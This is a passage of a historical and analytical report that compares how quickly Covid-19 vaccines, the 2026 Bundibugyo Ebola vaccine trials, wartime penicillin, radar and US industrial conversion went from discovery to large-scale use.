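Pfizer's forecast for 2020 fell from 50 million doses in late summer to 22 million in early December and then to 18 million. The company told NPR that its raw material suppliers had taken longer than expected to scale up. It also said the trial results had come later than it projected, so it had to put more effort into making vaccine for the trial. Officials complained that Pfizer had told them late and had not explained why, which the company denied. Unlike the other five companies, Pfizer had no priority for supplies under the Defense Production Act until it signed a second contract in late December.

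Most of the shortfall seems to come from the normal difficulty of starting production of a new product, compounded by a forecast that assumed everything would go right. Pfizer later doubled its batch size, made its own lipids (the fats that surround the mRNA) and cut production time from 110 days to 60. According to GAO, weekly output of all the authorized vaccines averaged 8 million doses until mid-February and 24 million between late February and late March. At the later rate, the total would have passed 300 million in the third week of April, almost four months after the date Slaoui had given.

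The delay mattered, because 243,000 Americans died of Covid-19 from December through February. But more doses in December might not have reached people quickly, because state officials often did not know how many doses they would receive or when, which made clinics hard to plan. By March 27 the government had distributed about 181 million doses, and health workers had reported giving 148 million.

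The main limit on vaccination changed during the program. The wait for trial results held up vaccination until December 2020, and then limited production slowed it until spring. By September 2021 the government had acquired 673 million doses, enough to fully vaccinate 373 million people, but in late August only 73 percent of adults had received at least one. By then the limit was mostly people's willingness to be vaccinated.

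### Candidates and plants that failed

Three of the six companies still had no US authorization in January 2022. In early trials, Sanofi's vaccine produced too weak an immune response in older adults, and the company had to delay large-scale manufacturing while it tried a new version. The FDA halted AstraZeneca's US trial for almost seven weeks in the autumn of 2020 because a volunteer became ill. Britain authorized that vaccine in December 2020, but the United States never did. Novavax had manufacturing problems and did not receive US authorization until July 2022.

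Janssen's vaccine needed only one dose, which should have made vaccination faster. But its main US supplier, Emergent BioSolutions, made ingredients for both Janssen's and AstraZeneca's vaccines in the same Baltimore plant. Workers there contaminated a batch, ruining as many as 15 million Janssen doses, and the plant stopped production from April to July 2021. Emergent had been short of quality-control staff, and the Defense Department had lent it some. On April 13, health officials also recommended pausing use of Janssen's vaccine after six reports of a rare type of blood clot. They lifted the pause ten days later.

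By October 2021 the government had contracted for 1.7 billion doses, 500 million of them from companies without US authorization. Spreading the orders across several companies was expensive, but nobody could have known in mid-2020 which contracts would be wasted. Pfizer and Moderna both used the new mRNA platform. If it had failed, the program would have had no vaccine until Janssen's in late February 2021, and would then have depended on the plant in Baltimore.

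### How much earlier research contributed

Researchers had worked on both the mRNA platform and the spike protein for years before the pandemic. Ordinary mRNA causes inflammation when injected. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, at the University of Pennsylvania, showed that changing one of its chemical building blocks greatly reduces that inflammation. Other researchers developed the lipid particles that carry mRNA into cells. In 2013 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million to develop its platform.

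Work on the spike protein grew out of outbreaks of two related coronaviruses, SARS in 2002 and MERS in 2012. The spike changes shape when the virus enters a cell, and the immune system needs to recognize it before that happens. In 2017 government and university scientists reported that two small changes to the MERS spike hold it in the earlier shape. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health used those changes to settle the design of their Covid-19 vaccine two days after the new virus's genetic sequence appeared.

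This earlier research explains most of the speed before phase 1, which Moderna reached in 65 days. Money could not have produced the same knowledge in 2020, just as it had not produced an HIV vaccine after more than 30 years of work. The program itself saved time mainly after that, between trial phases and in manufacturing.

Vaccines that used less of this research were also developed quickly. AstraZeneca's used an unmodified spike and still protected people. The Chinese company Sinopharm killed whole virus with chemicals, a method many decades old, and had a vaccine in use in 2020, though it protected people less well than the mRNA vaccines. The mRNA work may therefore have made the vaccines more effective without bringing the first one forward by much. General experience with coronaviruses and a target that turned out to be easy probably mattered more for speed.

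### A vaccine within 100 days

On December 2, 2020, Britain authorized Pfizer's vaccine, 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The 100 Days Mission aims to make tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of a new threat. The G7 group of rich countries established it in 2021, and the G20 endorsed it later that year, according to an opinion piece in the global development news outlet Devex.

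The trial procedure used in 2020 would not fit in 100 days. Two doses three weeks apart and two months of follow-up take 81 days, leaving 19 to design the vaccine, make trial doses, enroll volunteers and review the data. Regulators would first have to authorize a vaccine based on its safety record and the immune response it produces, then collect evidence of protection while people are using it. If volunteers received a single dose by about day 45 and researchers needed four weeks to measure their response, regulators would have just under four weeks for review.

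That schedule relies on work done before the outbreak. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026), written by two senior staff at the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, calls for research on the most dangerous virus families, adaptable platforms, factories in each region, trial sites ready to open, prepared regulators, quicker ways to measure immune responses, and money available from the first day.

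The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (January 2026) concluded that the 100-day target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Governments had cut research budgets, and the United States had closed Project NextGen, a federal program for better Covid-19 vaccines. The secretariat, which tracks progress toward the target, is due to close in March 2027.

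A large outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Zaire Ebola virus, has since tested the idea. The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared the outbreak on May 15, 2026. By November 29 it had recorded 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026). CEPI funded three vaccines within two weeks of the international emergency declaration. The Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough material for the first trials of Oxford's candidate. Volunteers received the first trial doses 80 days after the first reported case, less than half as long as in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016.

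The later stages were slower. The efficacy trial began in October with Ervebo, a vaccine already licensed against Zaire Ebola. On November 4 expert groups convened by the World Health Organization recommended adding two Bundibugyo vaccines, according to WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026). Volunteers in the trial first received Oxford's vaccine on November 30, 199 days after the country declared the outbreak. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine had reached phase 3 in 2020, 198 days after the virus's sequence was published. The starting points are not equivalent, and Moderna had far more money and ran its trial in a rich country. Even so, after six years of preparation, a newly designed vaccine did not reach an efficacy trial any faster.

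The Serum Institute had already made about 620,000 doses of Oxford's Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026), so manufacturing was not what held it back. Nobody yet knew whether the vaccine worked. The trial enrolls contacts of confirmed patients, who face a higher risk than the general population, so researchers should need fewer volunteers to get an answer.

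Money was also short. In August Lurie and Kelland wrote that CEPI needed $128 million in emergency funding to keep the late-stage trials on schedule. In September Norway and Britain together pledged $240 million to CEPI, but that money was for its 2027–2031 plan (CEPI, 2026).

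## Penicillin, 1940 to 1945: raising the yield

Covid-19 vaccine makers could produce millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, whereas penicillin clearly worked before anyone could make it in quantity. In May 1940 researchers led by Howard Florey at Oxford University infected eight mice with deadly streptococci and gave four of them penicillin. By morning the untreated mice were dead and the treated ones were alive, according to *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017).

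### Why there was so little

The mold that makes penicillin releases it into the liquid the mold feeds on. The Oxford team grew the mold in a layer on shallow broth, where it could get air. They needed up to 500 liters of broth a week and used baths, bedpans, milk churns and food tins before they designed a vessel for the purpose, according to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*. Each batch took about ten days (Costello 1966, *Patents in the Antibiotic Industry*).

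Scientists measured penicillin in units of antibacterial strength, and one patient needed about a million of them. With the early methods, a million units took about 210 liters of broth, so even 500 liters a week would have treated only two or three people. The drug was also hard to extract because it was unstable and sensitive to heat. Norman Heatley, an Oxford biochemist, moved it from the broth into a solvent and then back into water. American companies later found they could lose up to two-thirds of their penicillin during purification.

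In February 1941 the Oxford team gave penicillin to a policeman with a severe infection. He improved within days, but the supply ran out and he died. The team then chose children as patients, hoping they would need less of the drug. British chemical firms were fully occupied with war work, so Florey and Heatley went to the United States that summer to look for manufacturers.

### Better broth and better molds

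On July 14, 1941, they reached a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, that specialized in fermentation. Its staff started work on penicillin the next day, according to USDA's *Penicillin Opening the Era of Antibiotics*. The staff were already looking for a use for corn steep liquor, a by-product of making cornstarch, and tried it in nearly everything they fermented.

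| Change | When | Gain in yield |
|---|---|---|
| Milk sugar in the broth instead of ordinary sugar | Within weeks of the visit | About twofold, according to USDA |
| Corn steep liquor added to the broth | By December 1941 | About tenfold |
| A mold strain from a cantaloupe in a Peoria market | 1943 | About six times the yield of Fleming's strain |
| Mutants of the cantaloupe strain, made with X-rays and then ultraviolet light | After the cantaloupe strain | Two further increases |

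Together, the first three gains come to about 120-fold. Costello's figures imply a total gain of about 420-fold, because by 1945 a million units took half a liter of broth. The remaining factor of three or four probably came from the mutants, adding chemicals that the mold could turn into penicillin, and smaller losses in purification. This breakdown is rough because researchers measured the gains at different times and grew the mold in different ways.

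Improving the broth took months because the Peoria staff already had the ingredients, but finding a better mold took about two years. People sent soil samples to Peoria from around the world, but the best strain turned up on fruit sold nearby. That strain became the parent of every strain used commercially, according to USDA's *The Enduring Mystery of “Moldy Mary”*. More money could have paid for more samples, but the search also depended on luck.

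### Deep tanks

Surface growth limited the size of each vessel, and workers had to seed, check and harvest each one separately. At the first meeting with Florey in July 1941, Robert Coghill, who ran the Peoria laboratory's fermentation division, suggested growing the mold throughout a large tank of stirred and aerated broth. Companies already grew other molds in large vats to make industrial acids.

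Florey's mold produced only traces of penicillin when submerged, and only one other strain in a USDA collection of 1,000 produced any penicillin. Tank production therefore had to wait until Kenneth Raper's group in Peoria found a strain that gave acceptable yields in a tank. Spending more on factories in 1941 would not have replaced that search.

Engineering was the next obstacle. Bubbling sterile air through corn steep liquor made the tanks foam badly until the drug company Squibb found an additive that stopped the foaming. Large tanks also needed new systems for cooling and mixing. John L. Smith, a Pfizer executive, complained that the mold was "as temperamental as an opera singer" and that every later step was difficult too.

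Pfizer had used deep tanks to make gluconic acid, and its researcher Jasper Kane wanted to make penicillin the same way. The company risked spending millions on tanks only for a competitor to find a cheaper process, but Kane persuaded it to go ahead, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Pfizer's Penicillin Pioneers*. In early 1943 Pfizer bought an old ice factory in Brooklyn that already had refrigeration equipment. New equipment was scarce because of the war, so the works superintendent, John McKeen, searched the surrounding states for second-hand boilers and elevators. Penicillin researchers sometimes competed with Manhattan Project laboratories for equipment, according to MIT Technology Review.

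Pfizer opened the plant on March 1, 1944, about a year after buying the building. It had fourteen 7,500-gallon tanks, each of which held as much as 28,000 one-liter flasks. Pfizer was soon making more penicillin in a month than it had made in all of 1943, according to the American Chemical Society (2008). Tanks also cut the mold's shortest growing cycle from six days to three, according to Time's *Penicillin Production* (June 1944).

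### What the government did

The medical committee of OSRD, the wartime research agency, brought the drug companies together in October 1941 under its chairman, the pharmacologist A. N. Richards. At a second meeting, ten days after Pearl Harbor, the heads of Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle heard about the gains in yield from corn steep liquor. George Merck had doubted that anyone could make enough penicillin, but he now said industry could do it if his own laboratory confirmed the results.

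The companies agreed to put research teams on the problem and report their findings to the committee, which could pass them on with the company's permission, but they did not promise to build factories. By March 1942 they had made enough penicillin to treat one patient, and by June enough for ten more.

USDA shared its improved mold with the companies and licensed its fermentation patents royalty-free. Heatley spent several months at Merck, where he introduced a method of measuring penicillin's strength that became the industry standard. But the companies did not share everything. In August 1943 Richards told OSRD's director, Vannevar Bush, that only two of seven companies, Merck and Squibb, had a formal agreement to pool information.

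In 1943 the War Production Board, which allocated scarce materials, took charge of expanding penicillin output. It chose 21 of the more than 175 companies it considered and gave them top priority for construction materials and other supplies. Thirteen companies built plants entirely with their own money, four entirely with government money, and two with both (Swann 1983, *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II*).

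The government also rationed the drug and used rationing to test it. Companies supplied penicillin to the medical committee, at first for free and later at cost. Hospitals received it free in return for detailed reports, which eventually covered more than 10,000 patients. Chester Keefer, the Boston physician who ran civilian rationing, allowed its use only where other treatments had failed.

The clinical tests ran while companies were still trying to raise output, and they did not delay production. Unlike the vaccine trials of 2020, they gave quick answers, because doctors could see within days whether penicillin was helping a very sick patient. A shortage of the drug limited the testing.

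### Output from 1943 to 1945

Estimates of output around the end of 1942 range from enough for about ten patients a month (The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Probably Alive Because of a Moldy Cantaloupe from Peoria*, 2017) to enough for about 40 (Gross and Sampat). The annual totals in the table come from the American Chemical Society. The half-year figures are limits calculated from those totals by assuming that monthly output never fell.

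| Period | US output, billions of units | Monthly output, billions of units |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 1943 | At most 2.6 | About 0.4 in May |
| Second half of 1943 | At least 18.4 | At least 3 on average |
| First half of 1944 | At most 705 | 100 in May, 117.5 in June |
| Second half of 1944 | At least 958 | At least 160 on average |
| All of 1945 | About 6,800 | Nearly 650 in June |

Gross and Sampat give a monthly output of 425 million units for December 1943, but that is too low to fit the year's total of 21 billion. It does fit the middle of the year, when monthly output calculated from Time's figures was also about 400 million, so the table uses the 425 million for June.

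The supply of penicillin fell far short of military needs in 1943. According to HistoryNet, the US Army decided that spring to buy 150 million units a week for its hospitals, more than all the companies were then making. At the end of May the Army Service Forces' *ASF Monthly Report, Section 7, Health* (1943) described the supply as enough only for experimental work.

June 1944 is a better date for when the Allied forces had enough penicillin than September 1943, the date Gaynes gives. American companies had made 2.3 million doses for the D-Day landings, according to the National WWII Museum's *Penicillin Fact Sheet* (2017), and Florey later judged that there was enough for every severe British and American casualty. The earlier date is hard to believe, except perhaps for the most serious cases, because the whole of 1943's output would have treated only about 21,000 patients at a million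 units each.

Even then, Time reported that output was far behind total demand, because doctors were finding new uses for penicillin faster than companies could improve production. The Army received 85 percent of American output in 1944. Civilian hospitals could buy limited amounts from June 1944, and pharmacies began ordinary sales on March 15, 1945. British pharmacies did not begin sales until June 1946, and most British companies adopted deep tanks only after the war.

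Groups in occupied Europe made much less penicillin. French researchers produced enough for about 30 patients before the war ended. A Dutch yeast company in Delft made it in milk bottles from July 1944. These groups worked in secret and without the American mold strains, so their results are weak evidence of how fast a well-supplied program elsewhere might have gone.

### The bet on chemical synthesis

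OSRD's medical committee also supported an effort to make penicillin chemically, without mold. Chemists would have to work out the molecule's structure and then find a way to build it. Merck had seen synthetic vitamin B replace the natural extract, and some scientists promised synthetic penicillin within months. In May 1943 the Army still hoped that synthesis would quickly solve the supply problem.

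Making penicillin by chemical synthesis proved much harder. In early 1943 the Oxford group's published formulas still left out sulfur, which penicillin contains. That December OSRD arranged for nine companies to share findings from synthesis research that they paid for themselves. Merck reported making a trace of synthetic penicillin in January 1944, but researchers did not settle the drug's structure until 1945. The chemists John Sheehan and Kenneth Henery-Logan first built the whole molecule in 1957. Sheehan estimated that at least 1,000 chemists had worked on the problem during the war. Some of what they learned helped researchers develop new penicillins in the 1950s.

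The search for a way to synthesize penicillin chemically may have slowed production by fermentation, although pursuing a second method normally raises the chance of success. Gross and Sampat report claims that companies delayed building fermentation plants because they feared losing their investment if chemists found a cheaper method.

Costello thinks patents made the problem worse. Companies could not patent natural penicillin, and USDA held important fermentation patents, but a synthetic version might have given its inventor a monopoly. He argues that this prospect drew company research toward synthesis, the less promising method. Merck fits his account, because it favored synthesis and later used surface growth when it had to produce penicillin, but Pfizer does not, because it joined the synthesis program and still opened the first large deep-tank plant. The risk to investors would have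 mattered less if the government had promised early to cover the cost of any plant that synthesis made obsolete.

### How much sooner penicillin could have come

There was enough penicillin for the military about 49 months after the mouse experiment, and it went on general sale 58 months after the experiment. The Peoria laboratory received the mold 14 months after it. The next year and a half went mainly to raising yields and running small plants, and Pfizer then took about a year to open its large plant.

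The government's decision to mobilize is best dated to 1943, when the War Production Board gave plants priority, because the companies had promised only research in 1941. From 1943, it took roughly a year to supply the armed forces and less than two years to supply the public. Measured from the December 1941 meeting, the times were 30 and 39 months. Counting from 1943 makes the program look faster than it was, since much of the work on yields had already been done.

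An earlier start at Peoria could probably have saved the most time. The staff made their largest gain within about five months, using a by-product they already had. If Florey had sent them the mold soon after the mouse experiment, they might have made the same gains most of a year earlier. The Oxford research had cost only about $75,000 by Costello's estimate, so paying a few more laboratories to help would have been cheap. But the sponsor would have had to act on results in mice, because the Oxford team did not treat its first patients until early 1941.

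An earlier commitment to tanks might have saved more time, but the evidence is weaker. Suppose Pfizer had bought its ice factory in early 1942 and opened the plant a year later, before it had the cantaloupe strain. If every plant had started a year earlier and produced only a sixth as much, output in May 1943 would have been about 17 billion units instead of 0.4 billion. This assumes that engineers could have solved the foam, cooling and mixing problems a year sooner, and that the companies could have found the equipment. Engineers learned to solve many of those problems by running small plants in 1942, so some of the delay would have remained.

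Earlier commitment might have given the armies enough penicillin a year to 18 months sooner, sometime in 1943. That would still have been two to three years after the mouse experiment, mainly because researchers had to find a better mold and engineers had to learn to grow it in tanks.

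## Radar, 1935 to 1945: building a system around a new device

Unlike penicillin, which a doctor could use as soon as a factory had made it, a radar set could help stop a bomber only after someone had interpreted its signal, passed the information on, and sent a fighter or aimed a gun.

Radar sends out short pulses of radio waves and picks up their echoes. The waves travel at the speed of light, so the delay gives the distance. An echo from 1,000 yards away returns after about six millionths of a second. The antenna concentrates the waves into a beam, and the direction of the strongest echo gives the target's bearing. For an antenna of a given size, the width of the beam is proportional to the wavelength. A dish six feet across produces a beam about four degrees wide at a wavelength of 10 centimeters. At 1.5 meters, about the shortest wavelength in practical use when the war began, the same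 dish would produce a beam roughly 60 degrees wide, far too wide for aiming a gun. Engineers wanted shorter waves, called microwaves, but until 1940 they could not generate them with enough power.

### Chain Home

In January 1935 a committee under the chemist Henry Tizard began looking for ways to defend Britain against bombers. On February 26 two radio researchers, Robert Watson-Watt and Arnold Wilkins, detected a bomber near Daventry by the radio waves it reflected. They borrowed a BBC transmitter and did not use pulses until the first experimental system that spring. Hugh Dowding, who ran research for the Royal Air Force (RAF), provided £12,300 at once. In December the Treasury allocated £60,000 for five stations to protect the Thames estuary, according to the US Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015). The decision to mobilize is best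 dated to that allocation. These were the first stations in a coastal network called Chain Home.

| Year | Sets and stations | People, lines and procedures |
|---|---|---|
| 1936 | Work begins on five stations | The RAF creates Fighter Command under Dowding; trials of fighter control begin in August |
| 1938 | All five stations are working by March | Fighters practice by secretly intercepting foreign airliners; a filter room opens in October |
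| 1939 | 18 stations by September | Summer exercises test the whole system; telephone lines link the stations to Fighter Command and its squadrons |
| 1940 | 30 stations by summer, plus 31 Chain Home Low stations for low-flying aircraft | Trained men and women staff the plotting rooms and filter centers |

The trials at Biggin Hill airfield tested how close instructions from the ground could bring a fighter to a bomber. The RAF planned a few months of trials, but they took two years because almost every step after detection worked badly. Staff had to discard contradictory reports, plot each raid's track, choose a squadron and guide its pilots. The filter room combined reports from several stations to work out a raid's position, height, direction and size. Dowding insisted that officers and civilian scientists work side by side, and the scientists studied procedures as closely as equipment.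 During the 1939 exercises they noticed that controllers lost track of raids passing from one section to another, and recommended giving one officer the sole job of preventing this. By then a report could travel from a radar station to headquarters and out to the fighter bases in as little as four minutes, during which a bomber flying at 200 miles an hour would cover about 13 miles.

The RAF saved time by running these trials while builders were still working on the stations. If it had waited until March 1938 to start, two years of trials would have ended only months before the German air force attacked in August 1940.

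Britain had a working radar system when the war began, 54 months after the Daventry test, and used it at full scale about 11 months later. It reached these two points 45 and 56 months after the Treasury's decision. These figures overstate the residual lag because Britain was at peace for most of that time and its early budgets were small, though it had placed £10 million of radar contracts by September 1939.

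### Finding bombers at night

In daylight, controllers only had to bring fighters close enough for pilots to see the bombers. Tizard expected the Germans to respond by bombing at night. British researchers therefore also developed a radar small enough for an aircraft, and had an experimental set working by June 1939. In August the Air Ministry asked for 30 aircraft with radar within 30 days, and all 30 had it by the end of September, according to *Radar*, the US government's 1945 account by the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy.

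The airborne sets did little good at first because their range was too short to find a bomber unaided. In January 1941 the RAF flew 198 night sorties for every German aircraft it shot down. That month it opened the first six stations from which a controller could watch one bomber on a radar screen and steer one fighter to within a few miles of it, where the fighter's own radar took over. A better airborne set, AI Mark IV, followed in April, and the number of sorties per aircraft shot down fell to 47. Of the 435 night raiders shot down in 1941, 357 were shot down from April onward. Effective night defense therefore came 22 months after a working set existed, although the first 30 installations had taken less than two months. Because the new control stations and the better sets arrived close together, it is unclear from these figures how much each contributed.

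### The cavity magnetron

In February 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot, physicists at the University of Birmingham, first ran a cavity magnetron. Electrons in the device circle past hollows cut in a copper block, making the hollows resonate and give off microwaves. Earlier microwave generators had supplied about a hundredth of the power that radar needed. Randall and Boot did not fully understand why theirs worked, but its usefulness was obvious. The British navy put a fairly simple magnetron radar set, the Type 271, on escort ships in 1941, a little over a year after the first run.

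Other uses took much longer. In September 1940 a mission led by Tizard brought a magnetron to Washington as part of an exchange of military secrets. On October 12 its members suggested that the Americans develop two microwave radars, one for night fighters and one for aiming antiaircraft guns. The National Defense Research Committee, which later became part of OSRD, set up the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to do the work. It opened in November with about 20 scientists and eventually employed almost 4,000 people.

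The laboratory picked up its first echoes in January 1941, and by the end of May it had working prototypes of both radars. But American manufacturers delivered no microwave sets for operational use that year.

The Army named the gun-laying radar the SCR-584. Its antenna spun a slightly off-center beam around the line to the target, according to the Science Museum Group's *Aerial assembly and pedestal from SCR 584 tracking radar, c.1944*. If the target drifted off that line, the echo grew stronger and weaker as the beam turned, and the timing of these changes determined which way the motors turned the antenna.

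| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| October 12, 1940 | British mission proposes a microwave gun-laying radar | 0 |
| May 31, 1941 | Prototype follows an aircraft automatically | 8 |
| February 1942 | Army tests a truck-mounted version | 16 |
| April 1942 | Army orders more than 1,200 sets | 18 |
| December 1942 | Army approves the revised specification | 26 |
| May 1943 | First production set | 31 |
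| February 1944 | First combat use, at Anzio in Italy | 40 |

The test dates come from Military Wiki and the production date from FortWiki's *SCR 584*. Building a working prototype took only eight of the 40 months. The Joint Board's account suggests that the new equipment also served in Africa and Sicily, but it probably missed the main campaigns there, because the first production sets were still in approval tests in August 1943. The American Physical Society also dates the first combat use to Anzio.

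InfoAge, a museum on the site of the Army's radar laboratory in New Jersey, puts the number of sets built at more than 2,000, while FortWiki lists 3,825, with 1,275 from each of three companies. Three identical totals look more like planned orders than deliveries, so the lower figure seems safer.

The radar reached roughly mass deployment in August 1944, when gunners in England used it against V-1 flying bombs. One Sunday late that month, 105 bombs crossed the coast toward London and three reached it. Fighters and balloons stopped some of the others, and new shells with radio fuzes that burst near the target also helped the guns. August 1944 was 54 months after Randall and Boot first ran their magnetron and about 28 months after the Army's order. Officials had removed practically all limits on radar spending after Pearl Harbor, so 28 months is a reasonable estimate of the residual lag.

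The night-fighter radar was no quicker. A first version flew in a B-18 bomber on March 10, 1941, and the Air Corps passed a prototype to a manufacturer before the end of May. The SCR-720, the main production model from this work, entered service in 1944, about three years after the first flight.

### Between the prototype and combat

Staff at the Radiation Laboratory first expected to hand a rough working model to a manufacturer, which would then produce it. That failed, Gross and Sampat write, because few companies had experience with radar and those few were busy with other war contracts. Hundreds of subcontractors also needed detailed specifications, test equipment and small trial orders. Companies began sending engineers to the laboratory to learn about the device and prepare drawings, and built and tested new prototypes before setting up production lines.

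Some faults appeared only after factories had made the sets. In August 1943, investigators at General Electric's plant found an unwanted oscillation in the receivers of several SCR-584s, according to an Army report reproduced in InfoAge's *Radio Set SCR-584*. The remedy was to add a small resistor and reroute a wire. The Army's laboratory also recommended testing one new set from each manufacturer every month for the next four months. The laboratory was still trying to make the radar easier to move, because the components and housing were too heavy for the trailer it wanted to use.

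The SCR-584 also needed a computer to calculate where a shell would meet a moving aircraft, and power-driven guns that the computer could aim. Engineers had developed a suitable computer at the same time, "partly by accident" according to the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy. Nobody had worked out how to connect the British army's earlier gun-laying radar to the guns, and crews had to improvise links during the Battle of Britain. Scientists led by the physicist Patrick Blackett later found a way to smooth the radar readings into a usable track. Gunners needed more than 6,000 shells for each aircraft destroyed in autumn 1940 and 1,830 by spring 1942, by which time they also had better equipment.

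Radar created a large demand for trained people. Thirteen men needed about six hours to set up and align an SCR-584 radar. In September 1941 the US Navy estimated that it would need 2,000 maintenance technicians and more than 10,000 operators by mid-1942, but its schools could supply fewer than half of them in time. Army Air Forces radar courses produced 818 graduates in the first half of 1942 and 23,175 in the first half of 1945. Sets could also be hard to repair. When the radar on the German warship *Graf Spee* failed in October 1939, the crew took a week to fix it because the German navy had kept manuals and circuit diagrams off the ship for secrecy.

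At Pearl Harbor the radar worked, but the organization meant to act on its reports did not. On December 7, 1941, radar operators on Oahu detected the Japanese aircraft about 150 miles out and reported them. Only two people were on duty at the information center, and the senior one, on his second watch, assumed the aircraft were American bombers. There were no fighter controllers, and the Army had no electronic means of telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones.

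The US Navy took longer still to learn how to use radar in night battles. Off Guadalcanal in 1942, its ships had better radar than the Japanese ships, yet it suffered heavy losses in five night battles. In January 1943 it began giving each ship a Combat Information Center, a room where staff combined radar readings with reports from lookouts and other ships. It issued the first full instructions for these centers six months later, more than three years after manufacturers began delivering radar to the fleet.

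### Germany and Japan

Germany had better radar sets than Britain when the war began, including an early-warning set, Freya, that was technically ahead of Chain Home. Its navy had decided in April 1936 to fit radar to its cruisers and battleships, but it hid Freya from the air force until July 1938. The air force then connected its radars to the existing telephone network for ground observers, which was too slow. On the second day of the war, radar detected British bombers approaching Wilhelmshaven, but German fighters were only taking off as the bombers left. By December 18 the defenders were quicker, and only 10 of 24 British bombers got home. Germany still had no filter room, so controllers at night sometimes sent fighters after their own aircraft.

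In January 1939 German officials also ended work on the shortest wavelengths because they lacked technical staff and a powerful enough generator. In February 1943 the Germans recovered a magnetron radar from a crashed British bomber, and within six months they had a prototype copy ready for testing. By late 1944 they had nearly caught up technically, but they no longer had enough aircraft to carry the advanced sets.

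By 1936 the Japanese army had detected aircraft by radio, and in 1939 the navy detected ships with 10-centimeter waves. Neither service committed seriously to radar until after war began in Europe. The navy ordered a crash program in August 1941, but none of its ships at the Battle of Midway in June 1942 had radar. By 1945 Japanese sets were about as advanced as British sets had been in 1940. The army and navy ran separate programs and warning networks, and secrecy rules kept the civilian engineers who designed ship radars from going aboard to see them work.

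### Central direction and other explanations

The Office of the Secretary of Defense concludes that large efforts to develop technology "benefit from centralized, coordinated direction". It contrasts Tizard's committee and the Radiation Laboratory with Germany's competing agencies and Japan's divided services.

The American record only partly fits this conclusion. The Army and Navy developed their first radars separately, before any central agency existed. By December 1941 the Army had more than 350 sets for aiming searchlights and guns, and every Navy carrier had air-warning radar. Britain's navy also won the right to run its own radar program in 1935. Even the National Defense Research Committee, which coordinated American work from 1940, left the research to universities and companies. Germany's decision to drop microwave research shows that central decisions can also be wrong.

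Military strategy is another possible explanation. Britain expected to be bombed, while Germany and Japan planned to attack and were less interested in a defensive device. Germany's navy, which sent warships out alone to hunt merchant ships, adopted radar early. David Evans and Mark Peattie, historians of the Japanese navy, think this explanation is possible for Japan but cannot be proved.

Resources clearly mattered too. By one estimate, Japan had only 5 to 10 percent of the research staff that the United States needed for a full radar program, and its electronics industry was small. Germany gave it little help, whereas Britain gave the United States the magnetron. Because Japan lacked nearly all of the Allies' advantages, comparing countries cannot separate the effect of central direction from the effects of the others.

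Comparisons within one country are more informative. The RAF and the British army drew on the same scientists and industry, but the army's War Office wanted scientists to do as they were told and stay out of operations. The army's gun-laying radar developed slowly, though probably in part because antiaircraft artillery had low status. This suggests that scientists working closely with users mattered more than having a single research authority.

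The evidence for central control of radar information is stronger. Britain built its filter room before the war, but Germany did not put its warning system, guns and fighters under one headquarters until February 1944. The Japanese army and navy never combined their warning networks. When they tried to adopt a common system for identifying friendly aircraft, they lost the ability to tell friend from foe.

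## Idle capacity and converted factories in the United States, 1939 to 1944

Radar was a small part of what American industry made during the war. Between July 1940 and July 1945, factories also made 296,429 aircraft, 88,410 tanks and 2.7 million machine guns, according to *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026), a study of the car industry's conversion published by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a US defense think tank. Most of the plants and workers left idle by the Depression were back in use before factories made the bulk of these weapons. This weakens the common explanation that production rose quickly because war orders only had to put idle capacity back to work. If that explained most of the speed, a country whose factories are already busy could not do the same.

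### How much was idle

Unemployment estimates for these years depend on whether people on government work-relief projects count as unemployed. The economist Stanley Lebergott, whose figures were long the standard, included them among the unemployed, but Michael Darby counted them as employed in a 1976 revision. The steel industry's own statistics give a rough guide to plant use.

| Year | Unemployment, relief workers counted as unemployed | Unemployment, relief workers counted as employed | Steel output as a share of capacity |
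|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 17.2% | 11.3% | About 65% |
| 1940 | 14.6% | 9.5% | About 82% |
| 1941 | 9.9% | 6.0% | About 97% |

The 1941 figures are averages, and firms hired all year, so less slack remained by December. Ilzetzki cites an estimate by the economists Robert Gordon and Robert Krenn that the economy had no excess capacity by 1941. That seems right for steel but slightly overstated for labor. Even by Darby's count, roughly three million people lacked work in an average month of 1941, and millions of women took jobs later in the war.

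The timing of tank production does not fit the idle-capacity explanation well. Factories built 331 tanks in 1940 and 4,052 in 1941, about 5 percent of the wartime total, and built the rest after most of the idle capacity was already in use.

Manufacturers first used much of their idle capacity to make civilian goods. Car sales rose from 2 million in 1938 to 3.8 million in 1941, so carmakers were probably using little more than half of their capacity in 1938, and they filled the rest by making more cars. Slack in the economy probably helped the war effort most by leaving spare construction workers and machinists in 1940 and 1941 to build the plants that later made weapons.

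### The buildup before Pearl Harbor

US Army planners of the 1930s expected mobilization to begin on the day Congress declared war. They counted on civilian factories for 90 percent of munitions, because the Army's six arsenals could make only a tenth of what a force of one million men would need. *Arsenal of Democracy* (Hacker, 2025) reports that planners and industrialists thought mobilization would take 18 months, but it took several years. Roosevelt rejected the last version of the plan in 1939 because he did not want to hand the economy to a single powerful agency in peacetime.

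As it turned out, the country had more than two years to prepare before it entered the war.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1938 | France orders American fighter aircraft; Congress authorizes educational orders |
| November 1939 | Congress lets countries at war buy American arms for cash |
| May 1940 | Germany invades France; Roosevelt calls for 50,000 aircraft |
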